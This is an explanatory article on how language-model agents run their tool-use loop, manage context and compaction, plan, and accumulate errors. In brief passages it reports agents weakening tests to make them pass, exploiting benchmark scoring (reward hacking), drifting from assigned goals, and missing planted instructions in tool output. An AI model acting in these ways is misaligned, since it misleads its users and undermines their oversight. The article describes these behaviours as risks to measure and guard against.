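# The agentic loop: how language-model agents plan, use tools and learn from feedback, and how much they do without people

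## What a language-model agent is and what its loop consists of

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, works towards a goal by choosing actions that other software carries out. The software returns the result of each action to the model, which reads it and chooses the next action. This cycle is called the agentic loop. Companies sell agents that repair software, search the web and file expenses. Some users approve every step, while others look only at the finished work.

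Feedback loops and supervised automation are older than language models. A thermostat runs on a feedback loop, and the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of automation to research on remotely controlling undersea equipment. The newer element is the use of a program that outputs only text to pick the action.

### From text to action

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which is about OpenAI's coding agent, describes what happens each time software calls a model. Software converts the prompt, the text meant for the model, into a series of integers called tokens, each of which stands for a word or part of a word. The model produces new tokens one after another, and software converts them back into text. None of these steps changes a file or a bank account, so if a chatbot writes that it has deleted a file, the file is still there.

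The model also retains nothing between calls. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a blog tutorial, demonstrates this with a bare chatbot. The user mentioned that his shirt was blue and then asked what colour it was, and the reply was that the model had no way of knowing. The solution was to send the whole conversation again with every new message, and agents depend on the same method.

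Turning text into action takes a second program, the harness: the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools, manages its memory and enforces permissions. It also takes a convention, the tool call, which is structured output in which the model asks the harness to do something, such as run a command. The harness first puts a description of each tool into the prompt, giving its name, its purpose and the inputs it needs. A model trained to use tools can then reply with a short block of structured text in place of an ordinary sentence. One tool in the tutorial reads the temperature of a room, and the model's call contains the tool's name and the words "living room". The harness recognises the block, runs the matching function and adds the output, "25", to the conversation, where the model finds it on the next call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts the division of labour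 flatly: "The model never runs anything on its own." (Anthropic is the company that makes Claude.)

The temperature example also shows how little information the model has, and that an agent's next step depends on the text its harness sends back, whether or not that text is accurate. The user had not named a room, so the model made one up on this run and asked which room the user meant on others. There was no thermometer either, since the author had written a function that always returns 25. A second tool, for turning on the heat, at first returned an empty reply. The small model in the demonstration called it and then told the user that it could not control any heating. The author fixed this by making the tool return "The heat is now on", although no heater existed.

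### The loop and its three exits

Suppose a team of programmers keeps its code in a shared repository. Each member works on a copy and sends changes back. One of the team's tests, which are small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should, has started to fail. A developer starts a coding agent in her own copy and types "Fix the failing test." The agent can search, read and edit files and run commands, including one that sends changes to the shared repository. A passing test would not prove that the agent had fixed the code, because the agent could also make the test pass by weakening it. If the agent sent a bad change to the shared repository, it would affect the developer's colleagues too.

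In outline, the harness does this:

```
history = instructions + tool descriptions + user's message
repeat:
    if spending or passes hit a limit, or a person interrupts: stop
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    if reply has no tool call: show reply to the user and stop
    result = run the tool call
    add result to history
```

Anthropic describes a very similar session in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, in which no programmer set the sequence of steps beforehand. On the first pass the model runs the tests, and three fail. On the second it reads the faulty file and its test file. On the third it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its fourth reply is a sentence telling the user that the tests now pass. The loop ends there because that reply contains no tool call.

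Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, trace the loop to early methods such as ReAct, which had a model alternate written reasoning with actions. They call the loop "easy to draw and hard to validate". On any pass, the model can pick the wrong subgoal, give a tool the wrong inputs, fail to detect that a result is incomplete or contains planted instructions, or stop for the wrong reason.

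That last fault concerns the first of the loop's exits, in which the model finishes. The harness detects only a reply without a tool call. The model may have fixed the test, have a question for the developer, or wrongly believe that the work is done. Unless the user supplies a check such as a test suite, "the only thing deciding the agent is finished is the agent itself", as Anthropic puts it in its glossary for Claude Code. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes one remedy, which is to let a second model decide. Each time the first model tries to stop, the second checks a condition the user has set and sends the first back to work until the condition holds or the attempts run out.

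The second exit is a limit, usually on the number of passes or on spending. A limit ends the loop even if the work is unfinished. With a cap of two passes, the session in Anthropic's documentation would have ended before the edit. The agent can overshoot a spending cap because the harness receives the cost of a reply only after the reply arrives. The excess can be as much as the price of one reply, plus whatever its subagents (agents it has started to do parts of the task) spend before they stop. Without a limit, the loop runs until the model finishes, which can take a long time if the request is as open as "improve this codebase".

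The third way the loop can end is for a person to interrupt it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, pressing the escape key cancels the running tool call and returns control to the user. The user can also type a correction without stopping the agent. The model reads the correction as soon as the current tool calls finish, then changes course within the same loop.

A turn, as Bolin and Anthropic's glossary use the word, is everything the agent does between receiving a user's message and handing control back. It can include one pass through the loop or many; Bolin mentions hundreds of tool calls in one turn. But Anthropic's page on the loop calls each pass a turn, so its "max turns" setting limits passes. The tutorial *What is an agent?* calls each message a turn and the whole exchange a round. Readers therefore need to check how each source defines a turn before comparing their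 counts.

The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can handle in one call, including both what it reads and what it writes. The harness resends the history on every pass, so each file the agent has opened takes up room and costs money for the rest of the session. When the history nears the limit, most harnesses replace it with something shorter, a step called compaction. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. If the developer's first message also told the agent to leave the payment code alone, compaction could remove that instruction.

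### Agents and workflows

Many systems call models and tools without being agents. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer sets the sequence of steps in advance. In one workflow, a model writes an outline and, once the outline has been checked against fixed criteria, writes the document. The model cannot decide to skip the outline. In another, a model sorts customers' messages into refund requests, technical problems and general questions, and each kind goes to its own prompt.

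A workflow for repairing tests might run the test, send the error message and the relevant file to a model, apply the model's edit and run the test again. This works as long as the fault lies in the file the programmer expected. If the cause is a settings file elsewhere in the repository, the workflow has no step for looking there, whereas an agent can search for it. According to Anthropic, agents cost more and their errors may compound because of this freedom. It advises preferring workflows for well-defined tasks and keeping agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps.

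The border between workflows and agents is somewhat blurry. In one design that Anthropic classes as a workflow, a central model, rather than a programmer, decides how to divide the task, and other models then work on the parts. According to *What is an agent?*, a chatbot that makes one tool call to look up today's date is not yet an agent, because nothing in the task calls for a second step. It adds that most agents have some tools for observing and others for changing something, and alternate between the two.

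People have argued over the word "agent" for decades. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, quotes a 1994 remark that researchers who worked on agents found it embarrassing to be asked what an agent is. Willison, who writes about software, once collected 211 definitions from Twitter users, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. He settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. Other definitions include independence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, likes to describe agents as systems that do work for people independently, and business people often mean a replacement for an employee.

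Willison's definition is more useful for studying how agents work because it describes a mechanism without specifying how independent an agent must be. Here, an agent similarly means a language model that is run repeatedly towards a goal and has tools that let it act. This definition covers both a coding agent that has to ask before every command and one that works alone all night.

### Where people enter the loop

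The developer with the failing test can intervene at four points. Before the work begins, she can ask for a plan. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads and searches but does not edit the source files until she approves its plan.

She can also step in before an action runs. The harness holds back the tool call and shows her a permission prompt, a request to approve that one action. If she refuses, the model receives the refusal as the result of the call and usually tries another approach or reports that it cannot go on, according to Anthropic.

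The user can watch, interrupt or answer questions while the agent works. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not have the figure for the cap, so it pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again.

Once she has the result, she can read the changes and accept or undo them. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so edits on her own machine are simple to undo. Anthropic points out that the copies can't undo changes to remote systems such as databases. They also can't take back a change that her colleagues have already received.

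A person sees different things at each of these points. Zhu and Cai observe that a person who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command, and that one who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. They add that if an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control.

In a human-in-the-loop design, the agent waits for a person at set points, while in a human-on-the-loop design, it proceeds as a person watches and can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. The designs differ in what happens if the person does nothing. An agent that needs approval stops, but an agent that gives the person thirty seconds to veto an action goes ahead when the time runs out, even though the two screens might look almost the same.

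Many writers use the terms more loosely. Baum and Laux find "human in the loop" applied both to people who label training examples and to a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. One person can also hold both roles at once. A developer who watches an agent edit files freely, but must approve anything it sends to the shared repository, is on the loop for the edits and in the loop for the sending.

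An agent's autonomy is how far it acts without human direction or approval, and its capability is how well it can do the task. Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) that developers can set autonomy independently of capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weaker one can reasonably run alone on simple, well-defined jobs. Most benchmarks measure capability, so a high score does not settle how much an agent should do unsupervised. In Zhu and Cai's view, a narrow agent whose work is easy to check may warrant more freedom than a stronger one whose actions are hard to verify.

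## One turn of the loop, step by step

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a good harness to use as an example because its code is public and Bolin, an OpenAI engineer, has described how it builds each request. Suppose the developer with the failing test is using it. She types four words, but the model receives a far longer prompt, and she sees very little of it.

### What goes into the first prompt

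Codex sends OpenAI's server a set of general instructions written for the model in use, a list of tool definitions and a list of input items. The tools include one for running shell commands, one for updating a plan and one for searching the web. The user can add others through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for outside programs to provide tools to an agent.

The input items begin with the permission rules, which set which folders the agent may write to, whether it can reach the network and when it must ask before running a command. These rules apply only to Codex's own shell tool, and tools connected through MCP must enforce their own limits. Any standing instructions the user has saved come next, with the more specific ones later, followed by the current folder and the type of shell. The developer's message comes last.

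The server combines all this into one prompt. In Bolin's account, it puts its own system message first, then the tool definitions, the general instructions and the input items. Each input item has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. System messages carry the most weight, followed by messages from the application's builder, the user and the model itself. For models from GPT-6.2 onwards, the server now places the general instructions after the input, according to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching.

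### Two passes through the loop

The model's first reply contains some reasoning and a tool call. Codex runs the command, adds the reasoning, the call and the output to the input, and queries the model again. In simplified form, the second prompt looks like this:

```
 1    OpenAI's system message
 2    tool definitions: shell, plan, web search
 3    general instructions
 4    permission rules
 5    the user's standing instructions
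 6    current folder and type of shell
 7    request: "Fix the failing test."
 8    reasoning: find out which test fails
 9    tool call A: run the tests
10    output of A: cart total should be 90, got 100
```

The model now has an error message to work from. Its second reply asks for the file that calculates the total, and the third prompt becomes:

```
1-10  exactly as before
11    reasoning: the discount may be missing
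12    tool call B: show cart.py
13    output of B: the contents of cart.py
```

An identifier links each tool output to its call. The server returns the model's reasoning as a short readable summary and an encrypted block that only the server can decode. Codex sends the block back with each request, so the model can use its earlier reasoning even if OpenAI keeps no copy of the conversation.

A few passes later, the model edits the file, runs the tests again and ends the turn with a plain message that the total is now correct. If the developer replies that the discount should not apply to gift cards, Codex adds her message to the earlier conversation and starts a new turn with the longer prompt.

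### Why a session reads millions of tokens

Every prompt repeats the whole history because the model retains nothing between calls. Suppose that the first prompt holds 10,000 tokens and that each step adds 2,000 more. The second prompt then holds 12,000, the third 14,000 and the fiftieth 108,000. With a starting length S, growth d per step and N calls, the total is

N × S + d × N(N − 1)/2

For 50 calls, the total is 500,000 + 2,450,000 = 2.95 million input tokens, about 27 times the length of the last prompt. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so the total for 100 calls would be 10.9 million.

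In January 2026, Codex also sent the whole history over the network every time, partly to serve customers who do not allow OpenAI to store their data. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) reports that most of Codex's traffic has since moved to a persistent connection. Codex sends only the new items over this connection, and the server keeps the earlier ones in memory. Early users reported speed gains of up to 40%. If the earlier state is no longer in the server's memory or in storage, the request fails, according to OpenAI's *WebSocket mode*, and the harness must send the full history again. Even with the persistent connection, the model's prompt still contains the full history, so the arithmetic above is unaffected.

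### Caching the part that stays the same

The model has already processed nearly all of those 2.95 million tokens. As a model reads a prompt, it calculates intermediate values for each token, which it uses when processing later tokens. The values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if a new prompt starts with exactly the same tokens as a recent one, the server can reuse the saved values and calculate only the rest. This is called prompt caching, and it is why Codex adds to the end of the prompt and avoids rewriting earlier parts.

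On most OpenAI models since GPT-5.6, saving a token to the cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and each later read costs a tenth of the ordinary price. If caching works perfectly in the 50-call session, the server saves 108,000 tokens once and reads 2,842,000 from the cache. The input then costs as much as 419,200 ordinary tokens, or 14% of the price without caching. On some of the newest models, each cached read costs a twentieth of the ordinary price, which lowers the figure to 9%.

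Measured savings are smaller but still large. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, ran research agents on four models with a 10,000-token system prompt, using 40 sessions for each combination of model and caching method. With the best method for each model, costs fell by 41% to 80% and the wait for the first token fell by 6% to 31%. They recommend caching the system prompt but not tool results, because caching everything made GPT-4o 9% slower to respond.

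That advice probably does not carry over to long coding sessions, because the conversations in the tests were short compared with the system prompt. In the 50-call example, the opening 10,000 tokens are only about a sixth of what the model reads, so a harness that cached nothing else would miss most of the saving. OpenAI's current guide recommends preserving the history so that later calls can reuse it.

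The match has to be exact from the first token, which makes caching easy to break. The developers of PrivateGPT, a program for questioning one's own documents, put the current time at the start of the system prompt. The time changed with each request, so nothing after it could come from the cache. They fixed this by giving the date instead. Changing the tools or switching models mid-session has a similar effect. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of a conversation with the company's large Opus model that has reached 100,000 tokens. Passing an easy question to the cheaper Haiku model at that point would cost more than letting Opus answer, because Haiku would have to process the whole history afresh.

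In *Silent and Costly*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the PrivateGPT case and studied 120 caching defects that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents. In 108 of them, no error appeared and the agent gave the same answers, but the bill or the waiting time went up. The most common cause, with 37 cases, was code that turned caching on only for models with certain names, so renamed or new models ran without it. In another case, a program that reassembled the system prompt on every turn raised costs by roughly 75%. The sample includes only defects that somebody noticed and fixed, so it cannot show how common such defects are. The researchers also ran an automatic checker on 571 other projects and found 32 more.

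Caches also expire. OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes by default on recent models, while Claude Code uses lifetimes of five minutes or an hour, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. If an agent stops to ask for approval and the developer takes more than an hour to answer, the next call may have to process the entire history again.

### Compaction and what it can lose

Caching reduces the work of processing a long history but doesn't shorten it. At 2,000 tokens a step, the example session would fill a 200,000-token window by its 96th call. Codex therefore compacts the conversation when the number of tokens passes a set limit. In the first version, the user had to type a command to start compaction, and the model then wrote a summary that replaced the history.

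Most popular agents still use summaries, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). Bolin writes that Codex now calls a service that returns a shorter list of items, including an encrypted block that "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". According to OpenAI's guide to compaction, the list can also include items kept from the old history, and the block is not meant for people to interpret. This makes oversight harder, because the developer cannot read the block to check that an instruction such as leaving the payment code alone has survived, as she could with a written summary.

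No method of shortening the history can guarantee to keep everything that matters. *KVMem* (2026) argues this by comparing two histories that differ in one detail, such as whether the developer put the payment code off limits. If both shrink to the same summary, the model receives identical text from then on, so it cannot behave correctly in both cases. A larger summary lowers the risk but takes up the space that compaction is meant to free. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) therefore treats a summary as a prediction of what the model will need for the rest of the session.

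*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that exact numbers, exceptions to rules and edge cases are lost first, while general patterns survive. An instruction like the one about the payment code is therefore more likely to be lost, because it is an exception to the general permission to edit.

An agent can sometimes recover information lost in compaction by opening a file again. *CliffCompaction* (2026) measures how often the model Kimi K2.7 did this while repairing software under several methods of compaction. With its full history, the agent reopened files an average of 10.9 times per task. Three methods that deleted old tool outputs raised that average by 3.8 to 5.0, while summaries raised it by 2.35. The proposed explanation is that a gap in the history prompts the agent to fetch the file, whereas a plausible paraphrase discourages it from checking. But the summaries may also have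 contained what the agent needed, and the counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

Repeated compaction has its own risk because each new summary may be based on an earlier one. Codex shows users a warning that long threads and multiple compactions can make the model less accurate.

### How Claude Code differs

Anthropic's Claude Code has the same basic design. It sends the full context with each request, appends new material, relies on exact matches for caching and compacts the context as the window fills. It also puts the most stable material first, starting with the system prompt and tools, then the project's instructions, details of the session and the conversation. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* puts the system prompt at 4,200 tokens in a window of 200,000.

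Both harnesses also report changes by adding a message. If the user changes Codex's permission rules during a session, Codex leaves the old rules in place and appends the new ones. When a user turns on Claude Code's plan mode, Claude Code keeps the editing tools in the prompt because removing them would break the cache. It adds a message telling the agent not to edit files.

The main difference is in compaction. Claude Code replaces the history with a written summary, and the user can specify what the summary should focus on. It then reloads the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, from disk, so a rule in that file comes back word for word. A rule that the developer typed in her first message survives only if the summary includes it. For this reason, Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in the file.

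When Claude Code requests the summary, it repeats the existing prompt exactly and adds the request at the end, so that it can reuse the cache. A new prompt that began with "summarize this", followed by the history, would match nothing in the cache, and the user would pay full price for the longest prompt of the session.

The two harnesses also treated outside tools differently, at least at first. In Bolin's account, Codex puts the full definition of each MCP tool into the prompt. Claude Code by default includes only the names and loads a definition when the model searches for it, which leaves more of the context window for the task. OpenAI now offers developers a similar option.

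### Accuracy as the context fills

A prompt can fit in the window and still be too long for the model to use well. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested this with 15 office-style tasks, such as collecting exam dates from emails and a course website into a spreadsheet. The instructions stayed the same while the material the agent had to read grew from about 8,000 tokens to 256,000. Each model attempted 75 versions at each length, and a program checked the final state of the files and databases.

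| Material to read (tokens) | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 96.0% | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| 32K | 84.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 64K | 65.3% | 52.0% | 36.0% |
| 128K | 34.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| 256K | 14.7% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

The agents often made mistakes that a careful reader would avoid. One agent fetched the first 100 products in a shop's catalogue, found none that met the criteria and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Another correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Agents also overlooked explicit instructions about format.

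The steep fall is good evidence that tasks with more material were harder for these agents, but weaker evidence that a full context was the reason. A longer version of the exam task has more courses and exams, so there is more work to do and more chances to get something wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 also had a window of only 200,000 tokens, and the harness dropped the oldest text when the material exceeded it. All three models date from late 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

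Compaction hardly helped in this test. At 128,000 tokens, it raised Gemini's score from 21.3% to 24.0% and lowered GPT-5.2's from 38.7% to 36.0%, a difference of two attempts out of 75 each. Keeping bulky material out of the context worked better. When the models could write a short program that called the tools and returned only the final result, GPT-5.2 scored 49.3% and Gemini 30.7%.

A larger context window can still help. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared two versions of Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks, one with a window of 200,000 tokens and the other with a million. Both could keep notes in files and compact their histories. The version with the larger window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. The larger window let the agent keep more of its own history, whereas the extra tokens in LOCA-bench were new material that it had to search.

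Models also differ a great deal in how well they handle long contexts. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), Grok-4.1 scored above 50 with contexts of up to two million tokens. GPT-4.1 scored well with shorter contexts but fell below 30 at one million tokens.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effect of context length from that of the number of steps. Nine models carried out sequences of simple operations, such as updating account balances. They took the same number of steps with either the full history or a shortened history and a record of the current state. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% with the full history and by half with the shortened one. Mittal concludes that agents fail because of the number of steps, not the length of the context.

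Shortening the history also removed the models' record of their earlier work. The experiment therefore does not rule out a benefit from shorter prompts, which could have been smaller than the harm from losing that record. The models were small or fairly old, and the tasks were artificial. Still, the result counts against cutting the history merely to save money, and it suggests that long tasks would remain difficult even if every token fitted in the context window.

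## Planning over many steps and the build-up of errors

Fixing the failing test took only a few steps. Suppose the developer now asks the agent to store every price in the shop in cents instead of dollars. The change affects the cart, the invoices, the database and dozens of tests, and if one file is left in dollars, the shop could charge a customer a hundredth of the right price. The agent has to decide which steps to take and in what order, and then carry them out. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls the first task planning and the second execution. The change can go wrong because the plan was bad, even if the agent followed it perfectly, or because the agent lost its place in a good plan.

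### Deciding one step at a time

An agent can work without an overall plan and decide each step as it goes. Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *ReAct* (2022), whose name combines reasoning and acting. On each pass through the loop, the model reads the history and writes a short thought followed by one action. The researchers gave PaLM, a Google model, a few worked examples in this format and no further training.

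In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, ReAct finished 71% of tasks at best, against 45% when the same model wrote actions without thoughts. The thoughts helped it divide a chore into parts and keep track of them. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReAct scored slightly lower than PaLM reasoning from memory alone, with 27.4% of answers correct against 29.4%.

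Yao and colleagues read 200 of the answers to find out why. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures when the model relied on memory and for none of ReAct's. But faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% when the model relied on memory. ReAct often got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

Current models don't need the worked examples because their makers train them to reason before they act. The method's main weakness is that it is short-sighted. An agent that converts prices file by file may make thirty edits before it discovers that a separate accounting program reads the same database and expects dollars.

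### Writing the plan first

The agent can instead write a full plan before it changes anything. The planning call takes the request and whatever the agent has read so far, and returns an ordered list of steps. The developer can correct the list before the same model, a cheaper one or ordinary software carries out the steps. However, the plan can only reflect what the model knew when it wrote it. An agent that follows the plan strictly will go on to step 5 even if it finds the accounting program at step 4.

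Erdogan, Lee and colleagues measured how much this rigidity reduced success in *Plan-and-Act* (2025). One model wrote plans and another carried them out on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. With a fixed plan, the pair completed about 44% of the tasks. When the planner rewrote the plan after each action, they completed about 54%, but this required many more calls to the planner.

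A fixed plan works best when the steps do not depend on what the agent finds. Sinha and colleagues give the example of choosing a flight, where the agent checks the times, baggage rules and reviews for each flight, applies any discounts, then picks one. The same steps work whatever flights the search returns. A fixed plan for repairing a bug is less likely to work, because the agent has to look for the fault before it knows which file to edit.

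### Keeping a task list

A task list is a plan that the agent revises as it works. Codex has a built-in tool for this. The tool's definition, which Bolin reproduces, requires the model to supply a plan and lets it add an explanation. Calling the tool puts the current list back near the end of the history, so the model does not have to rely on something it wrote hundreds of tool calls ago. The call does not change the developer's files.

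The list shows which tasks the agent has marked as done, whether or not it has finished them. If the agent ticks off "convert the invoices" after changing only two of the three invoice templates, the list will still show that task as complete. Lists can also make an agent less flexible. Anthropic used to have Claude Code remind the model of its list every five turns. According to the company's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), newer models treated the reminders as instructions to stick to the list, and Anthropic replaced the list tool.

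### Handing parts to subagents

An agent can also give parts of a job to subagents. Each subagent receives a written assignment, works through its own loop, usually with its own context, and returns a report. The main agent reads the report instead of the files behind it, which saves room in its context window.

The method fails when the assignment leaves something out. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that gave short, vague instructions to research a shortage of computer chips. One subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. In the price conversion, one subagent might round half a cent up and another round it down, so the cart and the invoice would disagree.

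Subagents can still be worth using. In the same account, a lead agent with subagents scored 90% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's own research questions. It used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about four times for a single agent. Zhu and Cai note that comparisons with equal computing budgets cast doubt on some gains of this kind, which may come from extra computation rather than from dividing the work.

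*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 180 combinations of model, task and team structure, keeping the budgets equal. On financial analysis, where agents can look into separate questions at the same time, a lead agent with subagents did about 81% better than a single agent. On a crafting game in which each step depends on the one before, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. For the price conversion, these results suggest using subagents to find all the code that handles prices and a single agent to make the connected edits.

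### The arithmetic of errors

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and that one failure ruins the task. The chance that two steps both succeed is p × p, and the chance that n steps all succeed is

p^n

If p is 0.99, meaning the agent gets 99 steps in 100 right, it would complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

Solving for n gives the longest task that an agent can complete with a chosen success rate s:

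n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times as long. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it extends the task a model has a 50% chance of completing from 69 steps to 693. "The Illusion of Diminishing Returns", by Sinha and colleagues, takes its title from this effect.

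So far the formula assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. Suppose that it notices and repairs a share r of its errors. A step then ruins the task only if it goes wrong and the agent also fails to repair it, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − r). The chance of completing the task becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n

If p is 0.99 and r is 0.9, this is 0.999^100, or about 90%. Repairing nine in ten errors has the same effect on the outcome as making a tenth as many errors, although the repairs take extra steps.

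### Where independence fails

Errors tend to cluster, which can make the simple formula too pessimistic. For example, an agent might make no errors on 90% of its tasks but get one step in ten wrong on the rest. Its average accuracy per step would be 99%, yet it would complete 90% of its 100-step tasks, because nearly all of its errors would fall on tasks it would have failed anyway.

Measurements of real agents show some of this clustering. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

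The formula with repair is too optimistic when the misunderstanding that caused an error also keeps the agent from detecting it. If the agent wrongly believes that the shop already stores shipping fees in cents, it may write a test based on the same belief. The test will pass every time, and the agent will not notice the error. A repair rate of 90% for typing errors is therefore a poor guide to how often the agent will repair misunderstandings.

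Some steps also matter more than others. An agent that misspells a variable name usually gets an error message within seconds. But if it runs the conversion a second time on the live database, it multiplies every price by a hundred again, and all its remaining steps may use the wrong figures.

### Models that repeat their own mistakes

An error can also make the next one more likely. Sinha and colleagues found this with a task that tested only execution, since each model already had the plan and the facts it needed. They gave the model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

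All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first word. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Under the simple formula, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, well below its accuracy at the start. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even though the dictionary supplied all the knowledge the task needed.

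The decline might have come from the length of the history or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after a history without errors, so length alone did them little harm. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, which the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue an error-filled history with more errors.

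A mistake that the agent leaves in its history raises the chance of further mistakes. This self-conditioning does not affect p^n, because under that formula the task fails at the first error. When errors can be repaired, though, it makes repairing them quickly more valuable than the formula implies.

Reasoning removed the effect in this experiment. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why. Another possible explanation is that their training rewarded success at a task rather than likely text.

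Telling models to recheck their earlier answers worked less well. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks soon filled the context window, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns helped, but in Mittal's later experiment with nine models, described above, a shortened history made results worse. Deleting old turns is safest when the latest turn contains everything the model needs, such as a running total, which is rarely the case in a software project.

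Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single reply while getting at least 80% of the totals right. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula above, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps. DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six when it answered directly, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed more than 100. These models date from late 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

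A coding agent would not add up 2,000 numbers itself, since it could write a short program to do it. To look for the effect in more realistic work, the researchers went through other people's notes on failed agent runs. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are rough because an agent can also repeat itself when it has no better idea.

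### Drift from the original goal

An agent can also carry out each step competently while gradually moving away from the assigned goal, which researchers call goal drift. In a long run, the user's request becomes a small part of what the model reads, and compaction may remove some details of the request. Zhu and Cai mention a related problem in debates between several models, where the discussion can stray from the question over a long exchange.

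Arike, Donoway and colleagues measured how far agents stray from an assigned goal in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). Their agents received a goal at the start of a simulated stock-trading job and then came under pressure to pursue a competing one. Every model drifted to some extent. The best performer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a harness with additional support, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue whatever pattern the context contained.

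*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, and most of them withstood the pressure. But many drifted when the researchers started them partway through a run in which a weaker agent had already strayed from its goal. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. This looks much like self-conditioning, with another agent's behaviour in place of the model's own. It is also reason for caution when one agent takes over another's history, as can happen when a user switches models during a session.

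### METR's time horizon

The formulas above count steps, but real tasks do not divide into equal steps. METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

To calculate it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and software scores the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve of this form to the agent's results:

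P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. H is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which P is 0.5. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which P is 0.8, which is H × 0.25^(1/b). If b were 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of one hour.

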